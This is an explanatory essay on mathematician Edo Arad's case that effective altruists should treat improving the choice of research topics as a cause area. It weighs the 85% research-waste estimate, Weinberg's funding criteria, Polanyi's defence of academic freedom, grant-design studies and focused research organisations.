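# Edo Arad on improving science as a cause for effective altruists

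## Who Edo Arad is and the problem he saw in science

Edo Arad is a mathematician who co-founded EA Israel, the Israeli group of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. *Effective Altruism* (2021), a set of conference slides, lists global poverty, climate change and animal welfare among the movement's usual concerns. In 2020 Arad argued that science could do far more good if funders and scientists chose research topics better.

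Arad posts as EdoArad on the EA Forum, a public discussion site for effective altruists. He has moderated the forum, worked full-time at EA Israel on independent research and project management, and researched which problems and projects deserve priority. His posts from late 2023 and early 2024 are mostly about the statistics of cost-effectiveness estimates, and his main posts on science all date from one year.

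Those posts use two ideas from the movement. A cause area is a broad problem, such as global health, to which effective altruists direct money and work, and cause prioritisation is research into which problems to work on. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, another forum post, ranks developing the idea of cause prioritisation as by far the most valuable thing the movement has done. Effective altruists usually judge a cause by how much good a solution would do (importance), how little money and work the problem already gets (neglectedness), and how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability).

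Arad brought this habit of mind to metascience, the study of how science is done, funded and used, usually with the aim of improving it. The EA Forum's *Metascience* page includes under that heading both the faulty incentives of academia and attempts to estimate what scientific advances are worth. Arad cares most about the worth of different projects. His phrase is "prioritization in science", by which he means steering money and researchers towards the projects that seem likely to benefit society most. His relevant writing is short:

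- 2 December 2019: *A collection of researchy projects for Aspiring EAs*, a list of research tasks for volunteers.
- 29 July 2020: *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, notes on two papers from the 1960s in which Alvin Weinberg proposed ways to decide which sciences deserve public money.
- 31 October 2020: *Prioritization in Science - current view*, the nearest thing to a statement of his case.

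Arad's October post takes about four minutes to read. He called it "more of a dump", written to help him work out what he thought, and said the views in it were not original. He promised clearer and better-supported posts later. Anyone testing his argument therefore has to read the literature he relied on, especially one paper about medicine.

### Where the 85% comes from

Arad begins by stating that at least 85% of biomedical research goes to waste, a figure he credits to Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*. Iain Chalmers helped to establish the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, and Paul Glasziou is a general practitioner and professor of evidence-based medicine. Effective altruists had already seen this argument summarised in *Is most research a waste?* (2013), which a staff member at the careers-advice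 group 80,000 Hours wrote after having dinner with Chalmers.

Chalmers and Glasziou follow a piece of research through four stages and ask what goes wrong at each.

They begin with the choice of question. Public funding tracks the burden of disease only modestly, if at all. Hardly anyone had checked whether researchers study what patients and doctors want to know. In a collection of 334 studies, only nine compared the two sides' priorities. Those comparisons found some large mismatches. Only 9% of patients with osteoarthritis of the knee wanted more research on drugs, but over 80% of the randomised trials evaluated drugs. Researchers had assumed that pain mattered most to patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but most patients said fatigue did.

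The next problem is study design. More than half of studies start without reference to a systematic review, which is an organised search for and summary of everything already known on the question. Of 24 trial authors who answered one survey, 11 had known of the relevant reviews when they planned their trials. More than half of studies also take too few precautions against bias. For example, they often let the people enrolling patients find out which treatment the next patient will get.

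The third stage is publication. One review pooled 79 studies that tracked research first presented in conference abstracts, and found that only 53% of it had been published in full after nine years. Disappointing results were published less often, mainly because sponsors and researchers held them back and seldom because journal editors rejected them.

Even published reports often leave out information readers need. More than 30% of trial interventions are not described well enough for a doctor to repeat them, and researchers leave out over half of the outcomes they had planned to report. Some of this is easy to fix. Checking references and writing to authors can raise the share of trials with a usable description from about 60% to 90%.

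The arithmetic takes three of the four stages. Glasziou and Chalmers (2016), in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, work it through with 100 projects. Researchers publish 50 of them. Of those 50, 25 have reports good enough to use. Of those 25, about half, or 12.5, have no serious avoidable design flaw. As a formula:

waste = 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875, or 87.5%.

They rounded this down to 85%, or $170 billion of the roughly $200 billion spent on health research worldwide each year. They report that their first reaction was "that can't be right?"

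### The number leaves out bad questions

The formula leaves out the choice of question, which is the stage Arad cares about most. Glasziou and Chalmers state outright that the 2009 estimate did not account for waste in deciding what research to do, and add that a justifiable figure for it is hard to reach. Arad reads them correctly, attributing the 85% to faults of design, bias and access and treating poorly chosen goals as a further problem. But a hurried reader of his post could easily think that the 85% supports his case for better topics. It does not, because the formula would count a flawless, promptly published and well-reported trial as a success even if no patient cared about what it tested.

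One could add the missing stage, the choice of question, to the formula. As an invented example, suppose that half of all research questions were not worth asking, and that these were spread evenly across good and bad studies. The useful share of research would fall from 12.5% to 6.25%. Doubling the share of good questions would then double the useful share, just as doubling the share of published studies would. So the fault Arad describes could matter as much as any of the three in the formula. However, a pass-or-fail step fits his worry badly, since he thinks some worthwhile questions are worth much more than others.

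The stages also overlap slightly. A trial that repeats a question already answered is badly chosen, yet Chalmers and Glasziou classify this as a design fault. *Assessment of research waste part 1* (2018) comes closer than most work to measuring this kind of fault. It covers 39 trials of vitamin D supplements, published from 2005 onwards, that measured bone density or fractures. Fourteen were not novel, and another 13 added no new clinical knowledge, so 27 of the 39 (69%) were waste. This is one narrow field, and the reviewers judged novelty themselves. The figure also measures only redundancy, not whether vitamin D's effect on bones deserved the attention in the first place.

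### How well the estimate holds up

The formula assumes that faults occur independently. Glasziou and Chalmers acknowledge this assumption for design and publication, and argue that the correlation is modest. If all 25 usable reports per 100 projects came from well-designed studies, waste would drop to 75%, and if none did, it would be 100%. Dependence between faults can therefore move the figure by about ten points in either direction, so the broad conclusion still holds.

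A more serious objection is that the $170 billion estimate applies evidence from a small part of research to all of it. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, and Chalmers and Glasziou call it "reasonable to assume" that other research has the same problems. Yet they also report that over two-thirds of British government and charitable spending on biomedical research went to basic science and less than 10% to evaluating treatments.

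The word "waste" also lumps together patchily reported studies and fraud. Barnett (2025), in *90% of scientific research is crap*, accepts that the problem is large but calls such labels hyperbolic and unfair, because there are different levels of bad research. Glasziou and Chalmers think that rescuing unpublished trials and repairing poor reports might recover up to 75% of the loss, if people act before the data disappear. Informed people also make very different guesses about how much research is wasted. Raudasoja, in *Why most medical research is likely (still) waste, and less research funding*, discusses a podcast argument in which one doctor said 80% of research at the US National Institutes of Health was wasted and the other said it was nearer 20%.

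Newer studies count wasted trials instead of guessing. They take a set of registered trials and call a trial wasted if it was unpublished, inadequately reported or flawed in design. The results vary widely. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials of global gastroesophageal* (2025) found waste in 86.7% of 180 trials on acid reflux and hiatus hernia. *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation* (2026) found it in 21 of 26 trials. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials*, found it in 77.4% of 164 trials. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Profiles of research waste in randomized clinical trials comparing de-escalation and escalation*, found it in only 47.1% of 240 breast cancer trials.

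Much of the gap between the last two comes from publication, because 54.9% of the immunotherapy trials never appeared in a journal, compared with 22.5% of the breast cancer trials. Part of it comes from how the studies defined a flawed design. Li and colleagues counted a design as flawed if any item on a standard checklist showed a high or unclear risk of bias, and half of the published trials failed. Tang and colleagues counted only high-risk trials, and 16.1% failed. They also dropped the older rule that a trial is flawed if its authors cite no systematic review. Rosengaard, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Several methods for assessing research waste in reviews with a systematic search*, found the same lack of a common measure in studies of reviews.

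In both cancer-related studies, about four in five published trials met the reporting standard (80.1% and 83.8%), well above the half that the original formula assumes. The standard is fairly lenient, since a trial passes with about three-quarters of the checklist items. Design flaws and poor reporting can also occur in the same trials. In the immunotherapy set, the 37 published trials with design flaws account for all the waste among published trials, so every badly reported trial must also have been badly designed.

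Both teams also found less waste among large trials, which might suggest that the wasted share of money is lower than the wasted share of trials. But according to Medical Brief's *Scientists sound alarm on badly run medical studies*, Pirosca, Shiely, Clarke and Treweek examined a larger set of 1,659 trials from 84 countries, judged more than 60% too flawed to believe, and estimated that a higher share of trial spending, 88%, was wasted.

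Eighty-five per cent is best taken as a rough figure for clinical trials, probably too high for some fields and about right for others. These recent counts don't measure whether a trial's question was worth answering.

### Why Arad left reliability to others

Arad thought people were already dealing, slowly, with the faults that the 85% does measure. They were prompted by the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when other scientists repeat the work. Glasziou and Chalmers (2017), in *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research*, connect these faults to the crisis: poor design and poor reporting make a study hard to repeat, and unpublished negative results hide the evidence against published positive ones. Arad saw plenty left to do, but under the three-part test, a problem with an active reform movement is less neglected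 than one without. That is a reason to look at the choice of research questions instead, though Arad does not spell out this step.

His example of reform was Registered Reports, which change when peer review happens. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) sets out the steps. Researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If the reviewers find the question interesting enough and the plan able to answer it, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They may add unplanned analyses afterwards. A dull or negative result no longer prevents publication, which removes most of the motive to hide it or make it look better.

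The neuroscientist Chris Chambers is the format's best-known advocate. In *A vaccine against bias*, he recalls that a journal rejected his first paper in 1999, when a reviewer found the methods solid but the findings not very important. Let's Fund, a crowdfunding group with roots in effective altruism, judged his campaign a potentially exceptional use of donations, an assessment Arad cites. In *What was the impact of your donation?*, Hauke puts the sum raised at about $80,000.

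The evidence for Arad's view that reform was under way is mixed. Many journals offer Registered Reports, but researchers have published few of them. Chambers (2020) counted 215 journals that offered the format and about 300 completed reports, fewer than two per journal. The number of journals has since passed 300. *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* (2026) gives a total of 62 Registered Report articles at *PLOS One*, a large journal that introduced the format in 2020. Researchers find the format time-consuming, according to *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* (2025).

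Preregistration seems to have a large effect on results. *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology* (Nakagawa, Armitage and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison from psychology in which researchers confirmed their hypotheses about 40% of the time in preregistered reports and over 85% of the time in ordinary papers. Some of that difference may arise because people choose preregistration for riskier ideas. Good experiments on such reforms are also scarce. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025) surveyed 105 studies, of which only 5 were randomised.

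Registered Reports do affect which questions scientists study, since reviewers judge the question before the work starts, and Chambers notes that *Nature Human Behaviour* sets an extremely high bar for importance. But the reviewers are fellow scientists who judge scientific interest. Arad wanted to know how much a question matters to society, and he doubted that peer review rewards work for that.

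### From medicine to all of science

Arad extends the point about poor questions from medicine to the rest of science in a single sentence. He says he expects similar problems there, with researchers working on questions that do not look especially promising for society's welfare, but he offers no data.

Little evidence from outside biomedicine was available when Arad wrote his post. Two years later, when Purgar, Klanjšček and Čulina (2022) published *Quantifying research waste in ecology*, they could find no other estimate outside biomedicine, even for the three measurable faults. They found that 82% to 89% of ecological research is wasted through faults of design, publication and reporting, according to the Ruđer Bošković Institute's *Research Waste in Ecology Calls for Urgent Action* (2022). That is close to the medical figure, and it suggests that the general hunch about inefficiency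 is sound for at least one other field. The estimate does not cover whether ecologists study the right things.

Nakagawa and colleagues come closer, arguing that biologists often test poor hypotheses because they misread the theory behind them. They place this fault upstream of the other three. In a survey they cite, theorists in ecology and evolution reported that other researchers misinterpreted or misused their models 19% of the time and cited them only vaguely another 36% of the time. However, whether a hypothesis is poor in this sense doesn't determine whether it concerns something important.

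The comparison behind the medical evidence would also be hard to repeat in some other fields. Chalmers and Glasziou could show a mismatch in knee arthritis because there were patients and clinicians to ask, and trials to compare with their answers. Engineering and agriculture have similar users, but pure mathematics and particle physics mostly do not, so anyone repeating the comparison in those two fields would first have to decide whose priorities count.

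## Who should choose what scientists study

Governments have to decide how much to spend on particle physics, which has no patients they could consult. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a method for making such choices in the two papers Arad wrote notes on. US government spending on research and development, including space, had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg (1963) predicted that scientists' demands would outgrow what society would pay, and tried to work out which sciences should come first.

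He distrusted the usual panels of experts, who advised the government on their own fields and invariably asked for more money. He wrote that on such a panel "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same."

### Weinberg's criteria

Internal criteria concern how well scientists do a science. Weinberg listed two: whether the field is ready for progress and whether its people are competent. Only insiders can answer these. External criteria concern why anyone should pursue the science at all, and they have three parts:

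- Technological merit: the research serves a technology that society has decided it wants.
- Scientific merit: the research helps neighbouring sciences to advance.
- Social merit: the research serves human welfare and values, such as health, food, defence or cooperation between countries.

Weinberg thought the external criteria mattered more. He also thought that judging scientific merit should not be left to a field's own members, and he wanted people from neighbouring fields on every panel. His grades for two basic sciences reflect this approach.

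| | Molecular biology | High-energy (particle) physics |
|---|---|---|
| Internal criteria | Highest grades | Plenty to do, and the best people |
| Scientific merit | A+, because much of biology depends on it | Poor, because the rest of physics rarely needs its results |
| Technological merit | Probably very high, through medicine | Essentially nil |
| Social merit | Very high | Essentially nil, unless rival countries build an accelerator together |

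The two fields score equally on internal criteria, so a panel of insiders would have backed both. On external criteria, molecular biology deserved as much public money as it could absorb, but high-energy physics did not. Weinberg added that the low grades would not have bothered him if high-energy physics were cheap. He thought the most important resource it used was brilliant people who could have helped other fields more. He was happy for society to support small-scale science that scored zero on every external criterion, so his method covers only expensive fields, whereas Arad wants to prioritise much more widely.

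Physicists who accepted the criteria still disagreed about how particle physics scored on them. In *Two Open Letters*, from 1964, Victor Weisskopf, who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN, agreed with all three external criteria but thought that particle physics scored well on scientific merit, because protons and neutrons make up all matter. Weinberg replied that few other sciences needed its results to progress. In 1926, by contrast, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science.

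Weinberg's own grades have a mixed record. He was right about molecular biology. He also gave high marks to nuclear energy, his own field, while admitting his bias. He expected that reactors able to tap a practically unlimited fuel supply could be ready in ten to fifteen years, but such reactors are still rare.

A later criticism concerns grading fields one at a time. Bromley (2003), in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, credits Weisskopf with noticing that fields increasingly depend on one another, so that science does best when it advances along a broad front without gaps. Much recent progress in medicine came from breakthroughs in chemistry, physics and engineering. A funder who ranks fields separately may therefore underfund one that the top-ranked field needs. Bromley, who had been science adviser to the first President Bush, still wanted explicit criteria.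 He had also seen a priority list work in astronomy, where the US government largely followed astronomers' own rankings for forty years, although the astronomers became reluctant to change the order when surprising discoveries came along.

### A budget for basic science

In his second paper, from 1964, Weinberg asked how much science to fund in total. He thought applied research should compete with other ways of reaching the same goal. Arad picked out his example of a $200 million budget for slowing population growth in India, which could pay for research on contraceptives or for handing out existing ones. Basic research would then receive a fixed percentage of the money going to the applied fields it might feed. If that rate were 10%, and agricultural and medical research together received $20 billion, biology would get $2 billion. (These figures are invented, and Weinberg left the percentage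 for the purest science to politicians.)

The rule gives basic science a practical justification, but it also ties funding for basic science to existing spending on applied research. If applied researchers neglect a disease, the basic biology behind it would get little money, even if they neglect it because that biology is poorly understood.

Arad's own amendment concerns the line between basic and applied research. It draws on *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a 1997 book by the political scientist Donald Stokes, which treats whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it aims at a practical use as separate questions. Louis Pasteur's work on microbes did both. Weinberg knew that the boundary was vague, and enjoyed telling biologists that most of their work was applied, but Arad thought he still pictured a single line running from basic to applied. Arad concluded that the budget for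 knowledge-driven science should perhaps pay part of the cost of applied projects with good scientific merit. Otherwise, the people allocating each of Weinberg's two budgets would consider only one of the two benefits of a project like Pasteur's.

### The argument for academic freedom

Weinberg's approach requires outsiders to judge science. Many academics reject this and defend academic freedom, which in Arad's use means leaving the choice of topics to scientists and their expert peers, with minimal outside direction. In his October 2020 post, Arad sets out their argument in three steps:

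1. Scientists follow their combined curiosity, and so produce as much knowledge as they can.
2. The major breakthroughs came from linking surprisingly unrelated results, and nobody can know which knowledge will turn out to be useful.
3. Society should therefore maximise knowledge without favouring any direction, which is what academia is designed to do.

He says he did not try to give the argument its strongest form. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had offered a better version. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) describes a 1935 conversation with the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin as a decisive moment for Polanyi. Bukharin held that science exists to serve economic needs and that pure science was an outdated idea.

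Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if everyone can see the whole table and each person looks for the next piece that fits. A supervisor giving orders would limit the group to what one mind can do. Scientists see each other's progress through published results, and whoever is best placed takes the next step. This argument is stronger than the version in Arad's post because it relies on what individual scientists know rather than on their curiosity.

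Polanyi also argues that nobody can aim science at practical benefits. When asked on a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He concludes, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He also describes a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, began listing neglected subjects for universities to take up. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, found it vague and trivial, and saw almost no effect on the universities.

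The jigsaw shows at most that free scientists produce knowledge fastest, not that they produce the knowledge society most needs. Pielke and Byerly made this objection in Physics Today (1998), arguing that scientists' curiosity will not necessarily supply the information society wants. The bomb is also an awkward example for Polanyi because, although Einstein could not have foreseen it, by January 1945 a vast government programme was already steering physicists towards it. Polanyi does say that he is setting aside industrial and government laboratories.

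Polanyi wanted money to move to wherever scientists see the most promising work, rather than be split equally among fields. He and Weinberg both rely on scientists in adjoining fields to judge one another, but they disagree about whether usefulness to society should also count.

### Motivation, and the price of changing topic

A common worry is that scientists will do worse work on topics that interest them less. Arad does not know how large this loss is, but he says that companies seem to manage, people tend to grow interested in what they become good at, and a directed researcher can keep a lot of autonomy. He adds that if money moves to important topics, universities can hire people who already care about them.

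In the comments, Asaf Ifergan pointed out that academics mostly work for curiosity and prestige, and company staff for money and careers. Arad answered that this was his point: if other incentives work just as well, science could switch to ones that do more good. But Ifergan had questioned whether they would work on the people who choose academia. Shay Ben Moshe suggested private research institutes and laboratories as a closer comparison, since the work can be very similar but the goals are more specific. Arad did not reply. Ben Moshe's examples include Bell Labs and DeepMind, but also the Institute for Advanced Study, which lets its scholars study what they like. He expected that some such organisations had done badly, so the list cannot show whether giving researchers specific goals helps.

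The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets money aside for research on topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied this funding to measure how far scientists would move from their past work for a grant. Scientists valued staying one standard deviation closer to that work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. An abstract of an earlier draft, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of such a move at an extra $1 million a year.

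That is a lot of money for a small change in topic. In one example from Myers's appendix, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Unattractive topics may explain part of the price, since NIH staff told Myers they use these calls to fill gaps where they have no active grants.

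Myers found that directed research may still more than make up for its extra cost, because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research had been about equal. These comparisons are of scientific output, not improvements in health.

So Arad underestimated how costly it is to move established scientists to new topics. His point about hiring still holds, because the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) finds the large costs among scientists who have already begun their careers. Steering new posts and doctoral places might be much cheaper, but Myers did not test that.

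### Freedom from outsiders or freedom from peers

Arad also doubts that academics are as free as supporters of the argument suppose, because peer review rewards whatever is most prestigious and the judges are senior researchers with competing interests. This is a good objection to the claim that scientists simply follow their curiosity, but it doesn't support outside direction, since one could also respond by reducing peers' influence.

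The best-known evidence on research funding supports giving scientists more freedom in how they use it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with Mario Capecchi, a geneticist who asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third project, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting work.

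The economists then compared funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, with standard NIH grants. HHMI supports people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, usually renews them at least once, and is lenient at the first review. Standard NIH grants last three to five years, pay for a defined project and are hard to renew after a failure. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and tracked their work until 2006. The economists compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted this second group to resemble the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time.

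HHMI funding raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. This suggests they were taking bigger risks, and makes it less likely that HHMI had just picked rising stars. But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its appointments also bring money and status, so the study does not show that freedom caused the whole effect.

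It also doesn't address Arad's question, because scientists judged the work under both systems and nobody compared topics chosen by society with topics chosen by scientists. HHMI itself picks the broad area, biomedical research, and then gives people freedom within it. A funder could choose malaria because it kills so many people and then offer malaria researchers HHMI's terms.

More recently, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied features. Longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a national survey of researchers to estimate that dividing the current research budget better could be worth billions of dollars. This gives some support to Arad's broad claim that science allocates money badly. But the paper also finds that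 productivity differs enormously between researchers and that better ways of spotting talent would bring large gains, which is a reason to choose researchers better, whatever they study.

### Betting on unpredictable research

Arad accepts that some discoveries will always have unexpected uses, but argues that funders can still do better by backing research that looks more promising. Weinberg had gone further and called unexpected technological windfalls the exception. But he also admitted that scientists often see how one science bears on another only long afterwards, as with nuclear magnetic resonance, which became an important tool for chemists.

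A made-up example shows when Arad is right. Suppose that 3% of promising-looking projects succeed and 1% of the others do. If a funder splits 100 projects evenly between the two groups, 2 succeed on average. With 75 promising projects and 25 others, 2.5 succeed, so even a weak ability to predict success is worth using. But suppose that a success from the unpromising group is worth ten times as much. The even split now yields 1.5 + (0.5 × 10) = 6.5 units of value, and the selective one yields 2.25 + (0.25 × 10) = 4.75. Arad's reply therefore holds unless the largest benefits tend to come from work that looked unpromising. Defenders of academic freedom believe they do, but a few famous surprises aren't enough to show it.

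Arad's most concrete evidence is the apparent success of ARPA-style programmes. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, is a US military agency whose programme managers pick technical goals and pay outside teams to reach them. Its successes, which include the forerunner of the internet, show that directed research can succeed. But Arad concedes that other factors were involved, and he gives no count of ARPA's failures and no comparison group. ARPA also mostly pursues technology, which Polanyi had excluded from his argument.

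Targeted funding can also change how scientists describe their research more than it changes the research itself. In *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), particle physicists argue that targeted funding often misses its goals because scientists reword their existing programmes to win it. They suggest that governments match every new targeted dollar with an untargeted one, which would benefit their own field. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) offers some independent support for their complaint. It compares project descriptions with the resulting publications in European Union and NIH programmes, and finds that funding policy clearly reshaped the projects but had a more moderate effect on the published science. The paper attributes this to constraints on how researchers produce health knowledge, so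 rewording may not be the main reason.

A commenter called Tsunayoshi brought up the Soviet Union, where the state opposed pure science, took away much of scientists' autonomy, and spent a larger share of national income on science than richer countries did. Arad replied that he would have guessed that restricting pure science did harm, but the history looked much more complicated than he had thought, and he promised to look into it. Polanyi believed that all Soviet scientific progress came from original minds choosing their own problems, though he gave no evidence for this. He also pointed out that the Soviets stopped research in genetics for 25 years. The case is a poor test for either side because the extra money may have hidden the harm from lost freedom, and because the state sometimes dictated scientists' conclusions as well as their topics, which Arad never proposed.

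### Arad's prior and academics' interests

Arad admits that effective altruism depends on people being able to find out what does more good, so he starts with a prior, meaning a belief held before looking at the evidence, in favour of planning. He isn't sure how this should affect his conclusion. The admission is candid, but it is a weak argument for planning. Someone comparing ways to distribute bed nets can count deaths in many villages, but a funder choosing between research programmes can seldom run the same one twice. Success at comparing ways to distribute bed nets is therefore only weak evidence about how well funders can choose between research programmes.

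He also finds the case for academic freedom "suspiciously conservative", because it comes mostly from academics, whose freedom and status depend on the present system. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't refute the jigsaw argument. The same suspicion applies to people who advise on priorities, and to Weinberg, who graded his own field. The present system is also fairly new. In *Rescuing Science*, Turner (2026) calls government's role as the main supporter of curiosity-driven research a "radical experiment" that began in the 1950s.

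### What the 25% refers to

Arad thought it "very likely" that there are great opportunities to prioritise more in academia, "potentially massively more", but he put no number on that belief. He gave a 25% probability, which he called "somewhat unlikely but still possible", that the existing literature already contains clear arguments for it that would convince most knowledgeable people with an effective altruist outlook. He defined that outlook as wanting to maximise welfare and giving great weight to evidence and reasoning. Reading the 25% as the chance that prioritisation would work greatly understates his confidence.

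Arad's caution about the literature was sensible. Myers measured what scientists produce, as did Azoulay and colleagues, but neither study shows whether people end up better off when outsiders choose the topics. Even this narrower evidence is thin, and *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) still calls for more causal studies of how funding systems work. Arad also wrote that even if science needs more prioritisation, it is not yet clear how to do it well.

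## What Arad and his collaborators proposed and tried

Arad still ended his October 2020 post with three things that people could do:

- Research how to set priorities. Effective altruists' existing work might show which broad topics and technologies matter most, but he thought they were very far from being able to compare scientific projects systematically.
- Support selected projects. Many scientists already do very valuable work, so donors can find and fund it without changing academia as a whole.
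- Reform the academic system. People could redirect large funding schemes, change academic norms or make it easier to turn research into technology. Arad said he did not yet understand this well enough to write anything interesting about it.

One commenter suggested that effective altruists could publish more of their work as academic papers and pair academics, who often lack good data, with charities, which often have data but little reason to write it up.

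### Funding selected projects

Arad gave three examples of people already selecting projects. One was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. It looked for neglected opportunities, mostly in biomedicine, checked the science, considered the people involved and funded the projects it expected to have the most impact. Another was the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to animal products. It identifies the scientific questions that matter most for alternative proteins, looks for gaps in existing research and supports work to fill them.

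The institute has the easier task because its goal is fixed, so it only has to ask which research would lead to better meat substitutes sooner. A funder choosing across biomedicine might have to compare a malaria vaccine with a new tool for studying cancer, which is much closer to the kind of comparison Arad thought people could not yet make well.

His other example was only a proposal at the time. Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone wanted to create focused research organisations (FROs), temporary teams each dedicated to solving one scientific or technical problem that universities and companies neglect. A year later Schmidt Futures (2021), a philanthropic organisation, announced the launch of Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up FROs.

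Convergent Research writes in *About us* that it picks problems by holding workshops and commissioning technical studies to find out which technologies would speed up several fields at once and what is holding them back. It looks for work that needs too much coordinated engineering for a university lab and offers too little early profit for a start-up. The result is meant to be a public good, such as an open dataset. Its reasoning, which is close to Arad's, is that without deliberate agenda-setting, scientists' attention and money often spread across interesting topics that enable little further progress.

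Convergent Research, whose funders include Open Philanthropy, has raised almost $400 million since 2021 and launched almost a dozen FROs. The ten FROs it listed in April 2026 include E11 Bio, which is working towards maps of whole mammalian brains, and Lean FRO, which works on formal mathematics that a computer can check. That month, Convergent Research (2026) and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced two more, one for mapping connections in living brains and one for ecology.

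So the idea has attracted serious money, which shows that funders are confident in it but not yet that it benefits society. Convergent has still raised only roughly $80 million a year, while the world spends about $1.7 trillion a year on research and development, about 21,000 times as much. Some of the projects also don't obviously fit Arad's aim. Convergent says it weighs problems by their likely impact on humanity, but one of its FROs, Dragonfly, studies the cosmic web, the network of matter that connects galaxies. Weinberg might have rated Dragonfly highly on scientific merit, but its social merit is harder to see.

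Much larger sums may follow if governments adopt similar models. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported on a US plan called Tech Labs to fund independent research teams, and on a proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for 25 "X-Labs". Each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, or $250 million to $1.25 billion a year for all 25. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has since invited proposals for its own X-Labs initiative. The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative, Researchers Respond* compares Tech Labs to FROs, but describes its purpose as helping move inventions from the laboratory to the market. A government can therefore fund organizations structured like FROs without choosing topics for their benefit to society.

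### A project list and a team of volunteers

Arad had also tried to get research done himself. He intended his December 2019 list of projects to test two hypotheses. The first was that a concrete list of things to work on would draw more people into effective altruism. The second was that part-time volunteers who weren't experts could speed up the movement's research if they used the right methods. Conversations with many people had already made him doubt the second.

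In the comments, someone from the Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre at Oxford, suggested its research agenda for topics. Arad replied that advancing the agenda seemed to need something like a doctorate, and that amateurs could mostly just explain basic papers and review literature. He wished researchers would set aside small problems for volunteers, but wasn't sure that writing them up and correcting the answers would be worth the researchers' time.

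In January 2020 Arad announced a volunteer research team at EA Israel. Members would meet on Fridays for five hours, mostly to work on individual projects agreed with him in advance. He hoped they could contribute without taking up much of experts' time, and he set targets for the start of 2021.

| Measure | Acceptable | Great |
|---|---|---|
| Core members, attending over 75% of sessions | 3 | 10 |
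| All members | 6 | 30 |
| Research output | One project that each core member is proud of | 5 important outcomes |
| People moving from moderate to dedicated involvement | 1 | 5 |

An important outcome could be correcting a major mistake in a paper, or doing work for an organisation that would take an expert two weeks. Arad said the most likely cause of failure was that part-time volunteers without expertise might find it too hard to do interesting research.

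There is little sign that the team met these targets. EA Israel's 2021 progress report gives no results for the research team and says only that the group had published a description of it. The same report counts 34 active members in five reading groups, so people were willing to take part in other activities. EA Israel's strategy for 2020–21 says that most people who approached the group did not follow through on activities that had interested them.

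Arad later reported that nobody had contacted him to take on a project from the list. Going through it one-to-one with people who wanted to do research had hardly worked either. He thought that even a small research contribution is intimidating and slow, and that people struggle to work alone on somebody else's problem. In his view, most people have their own passions and ideas about what matters, and so have little reason to devote themselves to "subquestion 3.5.1". He thought recognition, useful skills and the company of others might help.

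Arad proposed taking one small problem and inviting people around the world to work on it together. An organisation would say in advance that it wanted the answer, and perhaps offer a prize, while local groups recruited the first team. He was unsure how far this could grow or how much good it would do. A small local team directed by ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had already failed.

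ALLFED's own volunteer programme suggests that Arad's Friday sessions also lacked regular support from people who knew the subject. *Case Study*, a description of that programme, mentions dedicated coordinators, a weekly call for the whole research team and further weekly calls in which a volunteer joins two or three other researchers on related projects. A volunteer giving five hours a week, the length of one of Arad's Friday sessions, would present for about 20 minutes at the smaller meeting. Such support takes up experts' time, which Arad had hoped to save.

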